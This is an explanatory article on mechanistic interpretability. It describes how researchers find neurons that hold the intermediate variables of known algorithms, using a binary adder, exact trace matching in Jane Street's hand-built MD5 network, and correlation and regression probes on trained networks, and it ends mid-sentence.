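# Finding the neurons that hold the intermediate variables of a known algorithm

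## What it means for neurons to hold a variable

An algorithm for an exact task, such as adding two numbers, computes intermediate variables, which are the values between its input and its output. Column addition, for example, computes a carry at every column. A neural network that does the same task also computes many numbers along the way, and some of them may match the algorithm's variables. A neuron's output may be positive whenever the carry is 1 and zero otherwise. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains the behaviour of neural networks by their internal computations, start with an algorithm that people already understand and look for the neurons, or groups of neurons, that hold its intermediate variables.

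### Networks and their activations

Stanford's lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* describe the basic unit of a neural network, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of these units working in parallel, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. When the network runs, the weights stay fixed and only the units' values, called activations, change with the input. The activations of one hidden layer form a vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Its activation trace is the list of values it takes over a set of inputs or over the steps of a run.

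A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. It carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next, and in the simplest version, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, set out, the update is

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ the previous hidden state, $U$ and $W$ fixed tables of weights, and $g$ the non-linear function. Anything that the network needs from earlier items has to survive in $h$.

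The transformer, the standard design for large language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, and feedforward layers transform each position's vector separately (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They use "neuron" only for the hidden units inside the feedforward layers. A single feedforward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates.

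### An algorithm as a graph of variables

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs to write the algorithm in a form that shows its intermediate values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a directed graph without loops. Some nodes hold the input, some hold the output, and the inner nodes hold the intermediate variables. Each node's value is a function of its parents' values, so one can compute the values in order, starting from the input. One can also set an inner node to a different value and compute the rest as usual, which gives the output the algorithm would have produced if that variable had been different.

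Two graphs can have the same inputs and outputs but different nodes in between. In a small example from Morrison (2024), *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, one graph doubles the input and then adds two, while the other adds one and then doubles the result.

| Input $x$ | Inner value of $2x+2$ | Inner value of $2(x+1)$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
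| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

Computing $2(x+1)$ and computing $2x+2$ give the same output for every input, so no test of outputs can tell the two algorithms apart. On what Morrison calls the standard view, a network implements the first only if some part of it corresponds to $x+1$, and the second only if some part corresponds to $2x$.

The two inner columns in this example are rescaled copies of each other, since $2x = 2(x+1) - 2$, and a network's weights can absorb any rescaling. A neuron that tracks one column therefore tracks the other just as well, unless the researcher decides in advance that only exact equality counts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem in its first example, which adds three numbers. One algorithm computes $x+y$ first and then adds $z$. Another could start with $y+z$. When the input $(x, y, z)$ changes from (1, 2, 3)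 to (2, 1, 3), $x+y$ stays at 3 while $y+z$ drops from 5 to 4, so no rescaling turns one into the other.

Morrison doubts that the search for matching parts will get far, because researchers have found such parts for only a handful of tasks and networks. He would rather define a network's algorithm by how fast the network learns related tasks. A network that implements $2x+2$ should need one adjustment to learn $4x+2$ and two to learn $4x+4$, while one that implements $2(x+1)$ should need two for $4x+2$ and one for $4x+4$. He trained two small networks on $2x+2$ from different random starting weights, and one then learned $4x+4$ and $8x+8$ faster while the other learned $4x+2$ and $8x+2$ faster. This is a clever way to distinguish two algorithms that might look the same from the neurons alone, but it doesn't show which neurons hold a variable.

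### The ripple-carry adder

Binary addition has more inner structure. In column addition of two binary numbers, each column takes in three bits: one from each number and the carry from the column to its right. The carry can pass from column to column, which is why, as LibreTexts' *Full Adder* explains, engineers call the circuit a ripple-carry adder. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the bits of the two numbers at position $i$, with position 0 on the right. The formulas in Meyer (2015), in *Digital Logic*, are

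$$s_i = a_i \text{ XOR } b_i, \qquad d_i = c_{i-1} \text{ XOR } s_i,$$
$$c_i = (c_{i-1} \text{ AND } s_i) \text{ OR } (a_i \text{ AND } b_i).$$

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two bits is 1. The bit $d_i$ is digit $i$ of the answer, and $c_i$ is the carry out of position $i$. Position 0 has no incoming carry, so $d_0 = a_0 \text{ XOR } b_0$ and $c_0 = a_0 \text{ AND } b_0$.

Take 11 + 6, or 1011 + 0110 in binary:

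| Position $i$ | $a_i$ | $b_i$ | Carry in | $s_i$ | Sum bit $d_i$ | Carry out $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry followed by the sum bits from left to right is 10001, which is 17. A carry arises at position 1 and ripples through the next two positions. The last carry and the sum bits are outputs, and $s_0$ equals $d_0$, so the four-bit adder's six intermediate variables are $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$, $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$.

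Some networks must hold a carry. Suppose a recurrent network receives the bits of two numbers in pairs, starting from the right, and must output each sum bit immediately. If it never errs, its hidden state must differ between a carry of 0 and a carry of 1, because the next output depends on the carry. Some function of the hidden state therefore equals the carry, though that function may be complicated or involve many neurons. A network that receives all eight bits together does not have to hold the carry.

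### Ways to store a variable

In the simplest case, a single neuron holds a variable. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron adds the three bits entering a column and subtracts 1. Its activation is 0 if at most one of the bits is 1, 1 if two are, and 2 if all three are, so the carry out is 1 exactly when the activation is positive. The neuron holds the carry, although its activation does not always equal the carry. Definitions of a match therefore include a rule for converting activations into the variable's value. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), an alignment assigns to each variable a set of neurons and a function from their activations to the variable's value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require every value of the variable to correspond to some activations.

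A variable with many possible values may instead be stored as bits across several neurons. Four neurons with the values 0, 1, 1, 0 can hold the number 6, though none of them tracks the whole number. A neuron-by-neuron comparison can then find the variable only if the researcher wrote it as bits rather than as a single number. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a looser shared code in the brain, where neurons in the visual cortex respond to overlapping ranges of edge angles, so the angle can be read only from the population.

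A variable can also lie along a direction, which is a weighted sum of neurons. Suppose one neuron has the activation $A = c + s$ and another has $B = c - s$, where $c$ is a carry and $s$ an XOR bit. When $A$ is 1, the carry may be 0 or 1, and the same is true when $B$ is 0. But $(A+B)/2$ always equals $c$. There is no reason to expect variables in the residual stream to align with single neurons, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the network's behaviour.

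ReLU acts separately on each hidden unit of a feedforward layer, which gives the individual axes a meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such axes a privileged basis. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) gives a reason why training might favour one variable per neuron there. If activations cannot be negative and large activations are penalised, the penalty is smallest when two variables that vary independently each have their own neuron.

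Some variables do not fit on a line. A decimal digit that wraps round from 9 to 0 can be a point on a circle, with one neuron for the cosine of its angle and another for the sine. The cosine is the same for 1 and 9, and the sine is the same for 1 and 4, so it takes both neurons to identify the digit. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites circles for days and months in language models, and periodic codes also appear in networks trained on modular arithmetic. A count can lie on a more complicated curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model that represents its count of characters as a position on a rippling curve, inside a subspace spanned by a few directions. No single attention head has enough effect to produce the curvature, so many heads each contribute part of it.

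The variable may also be absent. A network can add two four-bit numbers by weighting each bit by its place value and summing everything into one neuron, then computing the output bits from the total in later layers. Both 4 + 4 and 7 + 1 put 8 into that neuron, but the carry $c_1$ is 0 in the first sum and 1 in the second. If later layers receive only the total, no method can recover $c_1$ from their activations. A researcher who fails to find the carry will find it hard to tell whether it is absent or stored in a form they did not think to look for.

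The neuron $A$ above also shows the opposite complication, where one neuron serves two variables. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing it affects the behaviour tied to both. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons, so some neurons have to be shared. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and cite evidence that sharing can arise even when there are enough neurons. Assuming that variables line up with neurons is a sensible first guess for a small network, but it isn't enough on its own, and *Parasite Features* (2026) says researchers typically consider the assumption too strong.

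### Hand-built, compiled and trained networks

How good the guess is depends on where the weights came from. In a hand-built network, such as one that computes the hash function MD5, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, a person chose the weights. In a compiled network, a program translated the algorithm's code into weights. Either way, there is a true answer to where each variable sits, because the person or program put it there, and a search method that misses it has failed.

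An optimiser adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on examples, so nobody decides which variables the trained network computes, and these can depend on small features of the data. Whittington and Dorrell discuss networks that learn to classify four points by the XOR of two coordinates, where a third coordinate also separates the two classes by a gap. When the gap is wide, the trained networks use two hidden neurons that only follow the third coordinate, but when it is narrow they use four, one for each point. The algorithm is clear from individual neurons here, but the network is tiny and the researchers knew both solutions beforehand, which is not the case for most trained networks.

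### The search in four steps

Méloux and colleagues call the approach "what-then-where" because it starts with an algorithm and then looks for its location in the network. The reverse order starts with the part of the network that drives the behaviour and then interprets it. In practice, what-then-where has four steps.

1. Log the algorithm's variables. The researcher takes ordinary code for the algorithm, the reference implementation, and changes it to write down every intermediate variable. For the four-bit adder there are 256 possible inputs, so the log has 256 rows and six columns.
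2. Record the network's activations on the same inputs, in the same order. Each neuron now has an activation trace of 256 values.
3. Match the traces with the columns. The candidates are sites: a neuron, a group of neurons or a subspace, at a given layer and position.
4. Test each match by intervention. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which replaces the activations at the site with those from a second input, to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

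The number of comparisons in the third step grows quickly as the researcher allows more kinds of storage. Comparing six variables with each neuron in a layer of 100 takes 600 comparisons. The same layer has 4,950 pairs of neurons and infinitely many directions, so for all but the simplest codes the researcher has to fit the reading rule to data instead of trying every candidate. The fourth step is needed because activations can match a variable without helping to produce the output. Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from activations, finds this kind of unused information.

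Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for the first step, choosing which algorithms to try. A researcher can list the obvious candidates for addition, but there is no such list for most of what networks learn.

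## Exact matching of traces: the MD5 network

The easiest variable to find is a bit that a single neuron stores without noise. The neuron's activation trace is then identical to the bit's column in the log, so the researcher only has to look for equal columns. Cryptographers use this kind of search to extract secret keys from software, and a university student used it on a large neural network that turned out to compute MD5.

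### Looking for equal columns

*Attacks and Countermeasures for White-box Designs*, by Biryukov and Udovenko, describes how to do the search in programs that encrypt data with a secret key hidden in their code. An attacker has the program and knows the encryption algorithm, but not the key. He guesses a few bits of the key, computes some of the algorithm's intermediate values under that guess, and looks for the same values inside the program. If he finds them, the guess was probably right.

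A network without a secret key needs no guessing. Logging the variables and recording the neurons on the same $n$ random inputs gives one column of $n$ entries for every variable bit and one for every neuron. The matching then takes two steps:

1. Put the variables' columns into a look-up table.
2. Go through the neurons once and check whether each neuron's column is in the table.

With 2 million neurons and 1,000 variable bits, the last step takes 2 million look-ups instead of the 2 billion comparisons needed to check every neuron against every bit.

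A neuron can also represent a bit with values other than 0 and 1, for example with an activation of 3 when the bit is 1 and 8 when it is 0. To catch such cases, the researcher subtracts each column's first entry from the whole column and then divides by the first entry that isn't zero. The bit's column 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 0, −1, −1, 0 and then 0, 1, 1, 0. The neuron's trace 3, 8, 8, 3 becomes 0, 5, 5, 0 and then 0, 1, 1, 0 as well. Two columns become equal whenever one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, even if the sign is reversed. A column that never changes becomes all zeros, and the researcher discards it because it would match every other constant column.

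The same method works for whole numbers, but only if the log records them in the same format as the network, such as single bits or bytes. Exact matching also fails when the activations have small errors, so trained networks usually need a looser measure, such as correlation.

### How many inputs rule out chance

Suppose that every entry in every column were an independent toss of a fair coin. A neuron would then agree with a given bit on all $n$ inputs with probability $1/2^n$. With $N$ neurons and $V$ variable bits, the expected number of false matches is

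$$E = \frac{N V}{2^n}.$$

For 2 million neurons and 1,000 bits, $NV$ is 2 billion:

| Random inputs $n$ | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 2 million |
| 20 | about 1,900 |
| 31 | about 0.9 |
| 40 | about 0.002 |
| 50 | about 0.000002 |

Biryukov and Udovenko give the same rule in another form. The number of inputs has to grow as $\log_2 N + \log_2 V$, which here is 20.9 + 10.0, or about 31. Ten times as many variables would require three or four extra inputs. Accepting reversed bits doubles the number of possible matches, which adds one more input. A neuron that holds a whole byte gives up to eight bits of evidence per input, so about four inputs would be enough.

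The main problem with real traces is that, unlike fair coin flips, some bits hardly ever change. Suppose a variable and an unrelated neuron are each 1 on one input in a hundred. They agree on a given input with probability $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.9802$, and on 50 inputs in a row with probability 0.37. In nearly all of those cases both columns contain only zeros, so the researcher throws them out. But about one pair in 500 still matches by chance on columns that contain at least one 1, compared with one pair in $10^{15}$ for fair coins. It takes over 1,000 inputs to bring the chance of agreement down to one in 2 billion.

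A poor choice of inputs can keep bits constant that would otherwise vary. If all the inputs are lowercase English words, for example, the first three bits of every letter's code are 011. If the words also have the same length, the bits that encode the length are constant too.

Traces also depend on each other. Networks copy values from layer to layer, so the trace of one bit can appear in dozens of neurons. These matches aren't accidental, so more inputs won't remove them. The researcher has to work out from the weights which neuron computes the bit and which ones pass it on. More inputs also can't separate two variables that are always equal, such as $s_0$ and $d_0$ in the four-bit adder.

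Engineers who check chip designs have a similar problem when they look for equivalent parts of a circuit. *SMT-Sweep* (2025) describes the usual method, in which two parts that agree on random inputs are only candidates for equivalence. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for an input on which the two parts differ. If it finds one, the engineers add that input to the test set, where it may rule out other candidates. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two parts match on every input.

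### Bits split between several neurons

A designer can defeat the simple search by never storing a bit in one place, a technique cryptographers call masking. Instead of the bit $v$, a program can store a random-looking bit $r$ and the bit $r \text{ XOR } v$. Each stored bit looks random and unrelated to $v$, but their XOR is always $v$.

Biryukov and Udovenko find such pairs with another look-up table. They store the trace of every node in the circuit, then XOR each trace with each variable's column and check whether the result is in the table. Since 2 million nodes form 2 trillion pairs, limiting false matches to about one takes 51 inputs instead of 31.

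Trying every combination quickly becomes hopeless when a program splits a bit into more pieces. But XOR is addition modulo 2, so linear algebra can find the pieces without trying the combinations. The attacker solves

$$M x = v,$$

where each column of $M$ is the trace of one node, $v$ is the variable's column, and $x$ marks the nodes whose XOR gives the variable. The time this takes doesn't depend on the number of pieces. The attacker does need more inputs than nodes, because 50 nodes already have $2^{50}$ subsets, any of which could match by chance. With 1,000 variables, that means about 60 inputs for 50 nodes, and about 75,000 inputs for 75,000 nodes.

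It therefore helps to know roughly where to look. Biryukov and Udovenko recount how a team from CryptoExperts broke the winning entry in a 2017 contest for programs with hidden keys. The team reduced the program to about 300,000 nodes and drew a graph of how the top 5% depend on each other. They then picked out several groups of 50 nodes by eye and solved the equations for each group.

### Jane Street's puzzle

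The best-known use of exact matching on a neural network comes from a puzzle by Jane Street, a trading firm that published the complete network, including its weights, with almost no explanation. The example input "vegetable dog" outputs 0, as nearly every input does. Jane Street suggested that solvers start with the last two layers.

The puzzle dates from early 2025. Jane Street's undated account gives the month as February, and PromptLayer's *2025-03-10* (2025) describes the model's public repository, which has that date as its name. A later walkthrough, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), puts the release in February 2026. That is almost certainly a year late, since Park was already solving Jane Street's next puzzle that month (*I Dropped a Neural Net*, 2026).

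Jane Street's staff designed this network by hand instead of training it. All its weights are whole numbers, which training would almost never produce. According to the walkthrough, the network has 2,721 linear layers, 55 inputs for the characters of a text, and a single output.

Jane Street tells the story through one solver, a university student called Alex, who began with the last two layers and found that they test whether two 16-byte numbers are equal. For each byte, let $x$ be the value that the network has computed and $t$ the target. Three neurons subtract slightly different amounts from $x$, and the last layer combines them with the weights 1, −2 and 1:

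$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}(x-t-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-t) + \text{ReLU}(x-t+1).$$

If $x$ is below $t$, all three terms are 0. If $x = t$, only the last term is nonzero, and it equals 1. If $x = t + k$ for some positive whole number $k$, the sum is $(k-1) - 2k + (k+1) = 0$. So $h$ is 1 for the target byte and 0 for every other byte. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, which gives 1 if all the bytes match and 0 or less otherwise. The target bytes can be read directly from the biases of the second-to-last layer.

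What remained was to find a text that makes the rest of the network produce those 16 bytes. Jane Street had built the network so that solvers could not work backwards from the output with the usual gradient methods. Alex spent hours tracing small parts of the network by hand, then rewrote the whole thing as a set of equations and inequalities for a solver. The solver ran without finishing, so he began to simplify the network:

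- Many neurons simply copied one neuron from the layer before, so he merged each copy with its original.
- He removed the ReLU from neurons that could never receive a negative total.
- He merged neurons in the same layer that had exactly the same inputs and weights.

These changes reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Alex then calculated the highest and lowest values each node could take. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a SAT solver, with one true-or-false variable for each possible value of each node. That came to 200,000 variables, which the solver cut to 20,000 in a day before it stopped making progress.

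Because the solver failed, Alex suspected that the network computes something that is easy to run forwards and hard to reverse, like a hash function. A plot of the layer widths also showed a pattern that repeated exactly 32 times. He fed texts into the network, computed several common hashes of each text with ordinary software, and found that only MD5 matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

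This is also exact matching, but at the output. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so matching the hash of a single text is enough to rule out coincidence. However, matching outputs can't show which inner variables a network computes. For example, $2x+2$ and $2(x+1)$ always give the same output but have different intermediate values.

### One step of MD5

*The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) specifies the computation. MD5 first pads the message, appends its length in bits, and cuts the result into blocks of 512 bits. The network's 55 input characters are the most that fit into one block, so the network never needs a second block. The block has 16 words of 32 bits each, $X[0]$ to $X[15]$.

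Four registers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, also of 32 bits each, start with fixed values and go through 64 steps, in four rounds of 16. Each step computes one new word:

$$\text{new} = b + \text{rot}_s\big(a + F(b,c,d) + X[k] + T[i]\big).$$

$T[i]$ is a constant for step $i$, and a fixed schedule determines which message word $X[k]$ the step reads. $F$ is the round function. In the first round, it takes each bit from $c$ if the corresponding bit of $b$ is 1 and from $d$ if it is 0. The other rounds use different functions, one of which is the XOR of $b$, $c$ and $d$. Addition is modulo $2^{32}$, so a carry out of the leftmost bit is discarded. The rotation $\text{rot}_s$ moves every bit $s$ places to the left, and bits that fall off the left end come back on the right.

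A four-bit version is small enough to work through. Let $a = 0011$, $b = 1100$, $c = 1010$ and $d = 0101$, with the message word 0110, the constant 0100 and a rotation of one place. The round function takes its first two bits from $c$ and its last two from $d$, giving 1001. The sum is 3 + 9 + 6 + 4 = 22, which is 6 modulo 16, or 0110. Rotation turns this into 1100, or 12. Adding $b$, which is also 12, gives 24, and 24 modulo 16 is 8, or 1000. The registers then move along:

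| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0011 | 1100 | 1010 | 0101 |
| After the step | 0101 | 1000 | 1100 | 1010 |

Each step computes a new value only for $b$ and moves the old $b$ to $c$, the old $c$ to $d$, and the old $d$ to $a$. (Rivest's notation leaves the words in place and rotates the names, which is equivalent.) A new word therefore stays in the registers for four steps before MD5 discards it. A log of all four registers after every step has 64 × 128 = 8,192 columns, but only 2,048 of them hold new values. If the network carries the registers along in the same way, each bit's trace recurs in later steps, so a match alone can't show which step a neuron belongs to.

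Rotation has a similar effect. It only changes the order of the bits, so the word after the rotation has the same 32 traces as the word before it. A network doesn't need extra neurons for it, because the next layer's weights can account for the new order. In the first step, the registers still have their fixed starting values, so the round function gives the same result for every input and its trace is constant.

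MD5 otherwise suits exact matching well. Rivest notes that if a round function's input bits are independent and unbiased, its output bits are too, and he designed the steps so that a small change in the message spreads quickly. After the first few steps, the traces of MD5's registers look much more random than those of most algorithms would.

MD5's 64 steps also have to fit the network's 32 repeated periods, so each period probably computes two steps. Jane Street gives a period length of 48, but 32 × 48 is only 1,536, little more than half of the 2,721 linear layers. If the periods fill nearly the whole network, each has about 85 linear layers, or about 42 per step, so the figure of 48 may be a mistake. The clue that led Alex to MD5 was also weak. He asked ChatGPT whether common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation and was told that roughly all of them do, but MD5 has 64 steps. Comparing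 the network's outputs with MD5's still confirmed the match.

### Finding every variable

Alex went further because he had noticed that the network gave wrong hashes for texts longer than 32 characters. He hoped to use this bug to reverse the hash, so he needed to find where the network differs from MD5. He had Google's chatbot Gemini write an implementation of MD5, added code to store the sequence of values of each intermediate variable, and searched each of the network's 32 blocks for those values. He found which range of neurons held the bits of each variable.

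Jane Street doesn't say how many inputs he used, but he may have needed very few. If the 32 bits of a word sit next to each other in a known order, a random stretch of 32 neurons matches a given word with probability $1/2^{32}$. With 2 million starting positions and 1,000 different words to look for, a single input would give about 0.5 false matches on average, and requiring a match on two inputs would leave almost none. Searching block by block also helps with recurring traces, because it shows roughly when each copy appears.

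Jane Street writes that Alex matched every neuron to an MD5 variable, but adds that some ranges of neurons held intermediate values of the computation instead. This is to be expected, because ordinary MD5 code adds two words with a plus sign and has no variables for the carries, while the network needs about 20 layers for an addition. Jane Street's designers used a parallel carry adder, which works out the carries for many positions together. The carries are the same as in a ripple-carry adder, which works from right to left, but a parallel adder typically also computes whether a whole group of positions would pass a carry along. To identify those neurons, Alex would have needed a reference implementation of the adder as well. Partial sums can also differ because of the order of the additions. If the code computes $a + F(b,c,d)$ first and the network starts with $a + X[k]$, their partial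 sums differ even though the final sum is the same.

### The fault in the length

With the variables located, Alex could feed in a longer text and compare the network with the code step by step until they disagreed. The fault was in the first seven layers, which compute the length of the text in bits and should store it in four bytes, least significant byte first. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits. Since 384 = 128 + 1 × 256, the correct bytes are 128, 1, 0, 0. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0, although a byte can't be larger than 255. By this arithmetic, the fault should first appear at 32 characters, or 256 bits.

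The next layers compounded the error when they converted the impossible byte into bits. They produced 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, starting with the lowest place. Although 130 isn't a valid bit, the total is still right, since 130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384.

Logic gates made from ReLUs go wrong on such values. Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, builds an XOR gate as

$$\text{XOR}(x, y) = \text{ReLU}(x-y) + \text{ReLU}(y-x),$$

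which is correct when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1. For 130 and 1 it gives 129. Jane Street's gates may differ in detail, but they had the same weakness. An attacker can sometimes exploit it. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the paper behind Shamir's talk, used inputs other than 0 and 1 to attack a network that runs the cipher AES-128, and the attack succeeded every time.

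The faulty length travelled through the whole network, but only a few blocks used it, because the length is in the message word $X[14]$, which MD5 reads only in steps 15, 26, 36 and 51 of Rivest's schedule. The registers should therefore still match up to step 14 and go wrong from step 15 onwards. Alex worked out that a modified MD5 that makes the same errors in the right places would agree with the network on long texts too. This is much better evidence that he had understood the network than the matches on short texts.

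If he had tested only texts of under 32 characters, the traces could have matched on a million of them, and he would have had no reason to doubt that the network computes MD5. But the second byte of the length is always 0 for those texts, so a neuron that is permanently 0 matches it perfectly. He could detect such a neuron only by testing inputs on which that byte changes.

### How the answer was found

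Alex spent two days on the bug and got no closer to the answer. His modified MD5 still looked very hard to reverse. Rivest conjectured that finding a message with a given MD5 hash takes on the order of $2^{128}$ operations, and knowing where every variable is stored in a network doesn't change that. When Alex wrote to Jane Street about his discovery, he learned that the bug was an accident.

The answer came from guessing. Jane Street had left hints that the text is two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried the 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, but the list was too short. A longer list contained the answer, which according to the walkthrough is "bitter lesson", after an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

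The walkthrough reached the same answer without looking at the inner layers. It reads the target hash from the biases and tries phrases connected with Sutton's essay. The first phrase is correct, so the walkthrough's author may well have known what to look for. It also prints the target hash in two versions that differ by one digit, though it reports that the network outputs 1 for "bitter lesson". Solving the puzzle required the target hash, the knowledge that the hash function was MD5, and a good list of words. Matching the inner variables exactly wasn't necessary for the prize question, but it explained how the network works and where it fails, which is what an interpretability researcher wants.

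Jane Street's next puzzle, *I dropped a neural net*, used a trained network. Solvers receive its 97 linear layers in scrambled order, along with some data, and have to put them back in sequence. Over 100 people have done so. Park counts about $10^{122}$ possible arrangements and narrows them down with patterns that stable training leaves in the weights. Solvers had no known algorithm whose variables they could log and match to the network.

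## Correlation and probes in trained networks

Training rarely produces neurons that reproduce a variable exactly, unlike those in Jane Street's network. It only requires the final outputs to be good enough, so a neuron that tracks a carry might take values such as 0.03, 1.94 and 2.11 instead of 0 and 2. Many neurons may also represent the variable jointly, so that no single neuron's trace looks like the variable's column.

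Rescaling the columns, as in the MD5 search, doesn't help with either problem, so researchers replace the test for equality with a score for how well the activations predict the variable. But a score can also be high because the activations hold a related variable, or because the method used to read them computes the variable when the network doesn't.

### Scoring one neuron

The usual score for a single neuron is Pearson's correlation,

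$$r = \frac{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})(v_j-\bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_j (v_j-\bar{v})^2}},$$

where $x_j$ is the neuron's activation on input $j$, $v_j$ is the variable's value, and the bars denote averages. It ranges from −1 to 1. Shifting the activations or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it. If the neuron falls when the variable rises, the score is negative, so researchers compare absolute values. Moderate noise does little harm: noise with a third of the signal's spread lowers a perfect correlation to 0.95.

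Unrelated traces also correlate slightly by chance. On 256 random inputs, these correlations typically have a magnitude of about 0.06, and the largest of 600 will reach about 0.2. Using more inputs shrinks chance correlations, but it doesn't help when the neuron holds a different variable that is related to the one being sought.

Take the four-bit adder with random input bits, and a neuron that merely copies $a_0$. The first carry is $c_0 = a_0 \text{ AND } b_0$, which is 1 on a quarter of the inputs. The covariance of the neuron and the carry is $1/4 - 1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/8$, and their standard deviations are $1/2$ and $\sqrt{3}/4$, so

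$$r = \frac{1/8}{1/2 \times \sqrt{3}/4} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58.$$

The neuron has no information about $b_0$ and can't hold the carry, yet its score stays at 0.58 however many inputs the researcher adds.

Partial correlation is one way to separate the two. It removes from both the neuron and the variable whatever a third quantity $z$ predicts linearly, then correlates what is left:

$$r_{xv \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xv} - r_{xz}\, r_{vz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{vz}^2)}}.$$

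With $z = a_0$, the numerator for the copying neuron is $0.58 - 1 \times 0.58 = 0$. (The denominator is also 0 for a perfect copy, so suppose that the neuron has a tiny amount of noise.) The same calculation for other neurons gives:

| The neuron holds | Values for $a_0b_0$ = 00, 01, 10, 11 | Correlation with $c_0$ | After removing $a_0$ | After removing $a_0$ and $b_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
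| $b_0$ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0 |
| $a_0 + b_0$ | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0 |
| $a_0$ XOR $b_0$ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −0.58 | −0.71 | −1 |
| $c_0$ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total $a_0 + b_0$ has a correlation of 0.82 with the carry, so a clean neuron for the total would score higher than a noisy neuron for the carry. Controlling for both input bits rules out the total, but it gives the XOR bit a partial correlation of −1 with the carry, because $a_0 \text{ XOR } b_0 = a_0 + b_0 - 2c_0$ and only the carry term remains once the input bits are removed. Partial correlation therefore removes only the linear effects of the variables the researcher thought to control for.

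Chosen inputs work better here, and two comparisons are enough. Changing the input from 10 to 11 changes the carry, so the neuron's activation must change too, which rules out a copy of $a_0$. The activation must stay the same when the input changes from 00 to 01, because the carry stays at 0. This rules out $b_0$, the total and the XOR bit.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in language models. Suppose a researcher looks for neurons that respond to politicians and uses random words as the contrasting examples. Few random words refer to people, so a neuron for people in general would score as well as one for politicians. If the contrasting examples are all names of other people, a neuron for anything political would also score well.

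### Reading many neurons at once

When several neurons share a variable, the researcher can predict it from a weighted sum of their activations. Linear regression chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in $\hat{v} = w \cdot h + b$ that minimise the squared error, and reports

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (v_j - \hat{v}_j)^2}{\sum_j (v_j - \bar{v})^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Recall the pair of neurons $A = c + s$ and $B = c - s$, and let $c$ be the adder's first carry and $s$ the XOR bit of the next column. $A$ alone correlates only 0.65 with the carry, but regression gives each neuron a weight of one half and reaches an $R^2$ of 1.

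With many neurons, regression also fits noise. If 100 neurons are pure noise, their expected $R^2$ on 256 inputs is 100/255, or 0.39. Researchers therefore measure $R^2$ on inputs not used for fitting, where it is negative if the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without using the variable at all. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most,

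$$p_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert p \rVert = 1} \text{Var}(p \cdot h),$$

and each further component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. For $A$ and $B$, PCA happens to give the right answer: one component follows $s$ and accounts for 57% of the variance, and the other follows $c$ and accounts for 43%. If the two bits had the same variance, however, every direction in the plane would be equally good, and the components could be any mixture of them.

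For variables with separate classes, such as digits, researchers usually train a linear probe. It computes one weighted sum per class and turns the sums into probabilities:

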